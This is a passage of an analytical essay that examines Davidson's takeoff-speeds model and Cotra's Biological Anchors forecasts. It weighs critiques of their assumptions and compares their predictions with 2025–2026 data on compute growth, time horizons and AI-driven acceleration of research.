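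Kannegieter's argument about economic growth concerns something Davidson added to Biological Anchors. A bank might replace a trader who earns it $150,000 a year, and whose salary is $100,000, with a program that earns it $140,000. The bank gains, but total output rises by less than if the program matched the trader. The shortfall here is only 7%, so it would hardly change Davidson's results. Displaced workers are a bigger problem, because the FTM assumes that they immediately move to work AI can't do. Kannegieter also argued that automated tasks become a smaller part of the economy, but Davidson's model already includes that effect.

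Davidson conceded that his growth assumptions were "aggressive and unrealistic", but doubted that this mattered much. He argued that the share of GDP invested in AI matters more, unless slow growth delays wake-up. But investment is a weak point of the model. Davidson said that he hadn't modelled firms' incentives, and that AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to pay for training runs much above $5 billion, even after wake-up.

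Economies also create new tasks. The same reader suggested that the Industrial Revolution had automated perhaps 70% of the work that people did before it, and Davidson agreed. If new work keeps appearing, AI that can do 100% of the tasks of 2020 may not replace all human workers. Davidson suggested including any new tasks in the training requirement. But that requirement then depends on how long takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to predict.

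Davidson's addition also includes the returns to a larger research effort. The FTM raises research effort to the power of 0.7, so doubling the effort makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Kannegieter preferred a much lower value, citing Besiroglu's 2020 estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, lowering the exponent to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter found a delay of only two or three years with other settings, and pointed out that doubling every researcher's speed with an AI assistant is not the same as doubling the number of researchers.

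Davidson added that the average quality of researchers falls as a field grows, but the quality of AI copies doesn't. And if adding researchers helps very little, running fewer AI copies at higher speed helps a lot, which would make progress jump just as AGI arrives. So a lower exponent could delay AGI without slowing the last part of takeoff.

The argument about Taiwan applies to both models because both assume that chips keep getting cheaper. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made about 90% of the most advanced chips, and Kannegieter estimated that a Chinese invasion would set progress back by about 20 months. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035 at 40%. The expected delay is therefore about eight months, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the training requirement.

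Delays in deploying AI could matter more for takeoff. Davidson expected them to be short in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation than services for the public and have no wary customers. He also thought AI would take over parts of a researcher's job rather than whole jobs, so not many researchers would have to look for other work.

Davidson partly allows for slow adoption by making the gap smaller. He reasoned that if companies have to reorganise their work before they can use weak AI, AI that can readily do 20% of tasks will already be close to AGI. The reviewer doubted that a smaller gap can always substitute for a delay. Each improvement in AI has to be in use before it can speed up the next one. If that always takes at least some months, progress eventually stops accelerating, however small the gap is. This objection matters most near AGI, where the FTM predicts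 the fastest progress.

### If AGI needs new algorithms

Kannegieter's remaining argument is that adding compute to 2020-era systems will never make them reliable enough for many jobs, because they can't apply abstract principles to new situations. One piece of evidence was a set of visual puzzles on which people scored 91% and GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 33%. Later systems do much better, so GPT-4's score isn't good evidence of a permanent limit. Davidson replied that many such failures shrink with scale, but he accepted that full automation might need new algorithms, for example for memory, and that this could delay it significantly.

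Another critic argued that very little of Bio Anchors holds up if AGI does need new ideas. The critic accepted that enough compute would work without them, because developers could simulate evolution and search through possible algorithms until they found one that worked. But the critic expected researchers to find the missing algorithm long before anyone could afford such a search. The training requirement would still be real, but it could not be used to predict when AGI will arrive. Cotra thought breakthroughs were unnecessary and deliberately left them out of Bio Anchors, so Cotra saw the possibility of one as a reason to expect AGI earlier than the report estimated.

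A defender of the models answered that they only rule out the need for large, sudden breakthroughs. Many smaller advances can add up to a very different system, and the models include those as ordinary algorithmic progress. This is a good answer if progress has followed a steady trend because researchers kept finding new ideas, but it doesn't help if a necessary idea is missing and nobody knows how long it will take to find.

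Davidson's feedback loop could occur even then. A commenter on Kannegieter's review doubted that larger language models would become AGI, but expected them to become useful research assistants. With their help, researchers could test many more ideas and might discover an architecture that needs far less data and compute. Davidson's conversion from effective compute to automation would then be wrong, but he would still be right that AI speeds up the research leading to AGI.

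The reviewer also thought that new ideas might matter more than the FTM allows, but drew the opposite conclusion to Kannegieter. The reviewer's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before answering. This makes the model more capable in a way that ordinary measures of algorithmic efficiency don't capture. The reviewer thought another trick like it might be enough to reach AGI within a few years.

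Davidson found the specific arguments for sudden jumps unconvincing, but put about a 6% chance on a large one around the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress, at earlier rates, arriving at once. He also argued that takeoff could be fast without any jump. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compared such a takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but far too steep to ski down safely.

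The 6% covers a missing idea that arrives suddenly, but not one that takes decades to find. The model's closest allowance for such a wait is the 4% chance that AGI needs more compute than evolution used.

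## How the borrowed assumptions fared against data from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, John Crox compared some of the FTM's inputs with what had happened, in an update that Scott Alexander later relied on in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Crox replaced the growth rate of effective compute with figures from Epoch AI, and the training requirement with an estimate based on what AI could already do.

With Davidson's settings, the effective compute of the largest training run grew about 2.5-fold a year. In Epoch's data, physical training compute grew four- to fivefold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. Crox also cut the training requirement from 1e36 FLOP to about 2e32.

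| Change to the FTM | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement moves the date further than the faster growth does. Someone who knew the exact growth rates in 2023 but kept the requirement based on Bio Anchors would still have forecast 2034.

Crox's headline date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. He built these in a spreadsheet and left out most of the FTM's feedback loop. In the conservative scenario, physical compute and algorithms each slow to 1.5-fold growth a year, and the distance from 1% to 100% automation is eight orders of magnitude instead of six.

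Both changes together also shorten takeoff, but by much less than they bring its date forward. With the original settings, AI can perform 20% of tasks in 2036 and all of them in 2040. With both changes, it reaches 20% in 2026 and 100% in late 2028, so takeoff shrinks from about four years to between two and three.

That takeoff length still depends on a number from Bio Anchors, because Crox left the software returns at 1.25, citing Epoch research that supports a value in this range. To match the faster progress, he assumed research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Higher returns with slower growth in effort would fit the same past progress but make takeoff faster.

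### A guess about present automation

Crox derived the new requirement from 2024 AI systems. He estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3e25 FLOP to train, or 5e26 effective FLOP after counting algorithmic progress since 2022. Using prices as a rough guide to size, he put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a similar level and OpenAI's o1 at about 1e27.

He then guessed that such systems could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's central estimates, going from 1% to 20% automation takes two OOMs more compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. If the compute required rises evenly with each doubling of the share, going from 2.5% to full automation takes about 5.4 OOMs, which raises the requirement from 1e27 to roughly 2e32.

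This replaces a guess about brains with a guess about current automation. Crox supported the new guess with interviews of AI researchers and with tests in which late-2024 models scored about as well as human researchers given roughly four hours. Neither the interviews nor the tests give a percentage of tasks. His range was 1% to 10%, and he accepted that the true figure might be 0.25% or 15%.

Still, the new guess leaves less room for error than the old one. By the same calculation, 1% gives a requirement of about 1e33 and 10% gives about 3e31. That is a difference of about 1.5 OOMs, which developers cover in about a year and a half at twelvefold growth a year. The medians of Cotra's anchors, by comparison, range over 13 OOMs.

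The size of the gap now matters more because, if we start from what AI can do today, each order of magnitude added to the gap also adds one to the requirement. A larger gap then means AGI is further away, whereas Davidson concluded that it brings AGI sooner because he assumed a fixed requirement. Objections to the evidence for the gap are therefore now objections to the date too.

The new requirement also fits awkwardly with the rest of the model. Crox estimated a share of AI research tasks but used it to set the requirement for the whole economy, where automation may come later. With a requirement of 2e32 and a gap of four orders of magnitude, the formula in Davidson's code puts the 5% threshold at about 7e26 and the 10% threshold at about 3e27. A system at 1e27 would therefore perform about 6% of tasks rather than 2.5%, which is enough to start the model's investment boom. This early start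 to the boom probably accounts for some of the move to 2028.

### Whether the anchors held up

Alexander was kinder to Cotra in February 2026. He thought the anchors matched how far AI had come and how far it still seemed to have to go. He thought the forecast failed mainly because algorithms improved by 200% a year rather than the 30% Cotra had estimated. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the image classification behind her estimate.

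Alexander wrote that putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, but Crox found that those numbers alone give late 2034. To get 2030 or earlier, Crox also had to cut the requirement by a factor of about 5,000.

The growth figures differ too. Alexander wrote that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Crox put the expected growth at 2.5-fold and the actual growth at 12-fold. The measured rates are nearly the same, at 1.03 and 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, but the expected rates are further apart. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute, so he may have used the same figure for two different quantities.

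If Crox is right that Davidson's settings had effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, then those settings had physical compute growing about 1.9-fold a year. It grew four- to fivefold. The error on physical compute is about as large as the error on algorithms, so algorithmic progress accounts for only about half of the FTM's error on growth.

Alexander had argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving a plausible one in the middle. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that absurd estimates at both ends should make us doubt the method that produced the middle ones. Averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the method has no connection to the answer. The critic also said that estimating the compute needed for AGI was the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra had got it seriously wrong.

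The critic is right that the requirement mattered, but nobody has shown that Cotra got it wrong. Crox's 2e32 is also a guess, and it lies between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. Epoch could measure how fast compute and algorithms grew, but nobody can measure the requirement until someone trains AGI, so it is too early to say that Cotra's estimate "held up" or was "seriously wrong".

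Alexander also thought that recent data had ruled out the short-horizon anchor. He relied on the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time, and by early 2026 it was many hours. But Cotra's horizon length is how long a model must think per data point *during training*. Language models learn largely by predicting the next piece of text, which is about as short a horizon as possible. If they can then do a day's programming, short-horizon training may go further than Cotra feared, although developers now also train models on longer tasks.

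The two also disagreed about whether AI had changed as Yudkowsky predicted. The critic pointed to reasoning models, which think for longer before answering. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that longer thinking had provided about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, perhaps mainly in programming and mathematics. The shift toward longer thinking counts against Bio Anchors more than the FTM, because Davidson had already included an option to trade training compute for thinking time.

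David Schneider-Joseph made a more damaging point in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. To judge how efficient AI was compared with the brain, Cotra had compared other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

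Nothing ties the estimate to a particular year, but both models treat it as the compute required with 2020 algorithms and subtract the progress made since then. Moving the starting year by 20 years changes the remaining requirement by about 2.4 orders of magnitude at the rate of progress assumed in Bio Anchors, and by 9.5 at the measured rate of threefold a year. The faster algorithms improve, the more the choice of starting year matters. Crox's method avoids this problem because it starts from systems that exist.

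### What later models use instead

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Epoch AI's GATE, a later model of AI automation, uses the Bio Anchors method to determine the training requirement, as the FTM does. GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034, so an early date doesn't show that a model has stopped relying on estimates based on the brain.

The AI Futures Model, which the same post introduced in December 2025, does not use the brain comparison. The forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons, guess what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's whole coding staff, and calculate how much effective compute would produce that horizon. Other parts of the model cover how AI learns to choose research directions and experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste.

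The trend behind this extrapolation is fairly solid. In January 2026, METR (2026) shortened its estimate of how long time horizons have taken to double since 2023, from about 165 days to 131. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

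Choosing the horizon that AI needs is harder. If 27 hours is right and the pace holds, a working month is about ten months away and a working year about 22. In August 2026, the forecasters conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough and noted strong disagreement about whether each doubling should get easier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason for caution: going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

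Performance on tests may also overstate performance at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. METR's newer tests also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

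The forecasters responded to these problems in August by adding two other ways to set the requirement: AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", or how much AI speeds up programmers. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that uplift was 2x, that the amount above 1x doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to 20x. Going from 2x to 20x would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The end point is clearer than with time horizons, but the starting point is no clearer. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4x, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR itself thought was too low.

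Using data on AI instead of brains has not made the forecasts stable. The December 2025 model moved the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because of modelling changes rather than new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median had since moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden studied a narrower question, whether AI that has fully automated AI research could keep improving itself faster and faster without more computing power. Their model starts when AI research is already fully automated, so the speed of improvement it predicts doesn't depend on how much compute it took to get there. They would need a training requirement only to say when the process starts. They do need the rate at which research effort turns into better software, which they estimate from trends in algorithmic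 efficiency. Their model therefore doesn't use Cotra's anchors, but it still depends on this rate, for which the FTM also relied on Bio Anchors.

### The evidence of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimates how much AI is already speeding up AI research, the quantity that drives the FTM's feedback loop. With access to Anthropic's internal information, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

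In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. They all now expect AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, the milestone closest to Davidson's AGI, will arrive before 2028.

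The 1.7 also helps in judging the FTM, because it falls within the range of 1.3 to 1.8 that Davidson expected at the start of takeoff. If METR's estimate is right and applies beyond one company, takeoff as he defines it may have begun around 2026, as in Crox's version of the model, and not in 2036. But Crox expected AI to speed up progress very little in 2026 and 2027. Either AI has automated more research than he assumed, or automation helps more than his version implies.

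In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI research being fully automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after that. The recent speed-up came from more research labour without a matching acceleration in compute, which he took as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments blocks faster progress from the start. He thought the shortage could still slow progress later. Some of the speed-up also seemed to come from progress being easier than before, so he slightly raised his estimate of what research effort yields, which points towards higher software returns than the value he fitted in 2023.

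Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that limits on running research in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI automates the research. The FTM allows for such limits by penalizing parallel work, but data from before full automation can't show how severe they will be with millions of AI researchers.

Cotra, who now works at METR, has also had to revise forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks.

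### Which forecasts are ready for checking

| Part of the FTM | Davidson's figure | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of effective compute | About 2.5-fold a year | About twelvefold, from Epoch's data |
| AI can readily perform 20% of tasks | 2036 | No direct measurement; perhaps around 2026 |
| Speed-up of AI research at that point | 1.3 to 1.8 times | About 1.7 times at Anthropic |
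| Training requirement | 1e36 FLOP | Only indirect estimates, such as Crox's 2e32 |
| Full automation | 2040 | Not yet reached; recent forecasts are much earlier |
| Takeoff length | About 4 years | Unknown until takeoff ends |

Only the assumption in the first row was clearly wrong. The requirement now looks too high and the date of full automation too late, but mostly in comparison with other forecasts.

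Takeoff length will be the hardest to check, even after AGI arrives. Nobody tracks what share of cognitive tasks AI *could readily* perform, so the start of takeoff is hard to date. If takeoff lasts two or three years, a one-year error in dating its start would change the measured length by a third or more.
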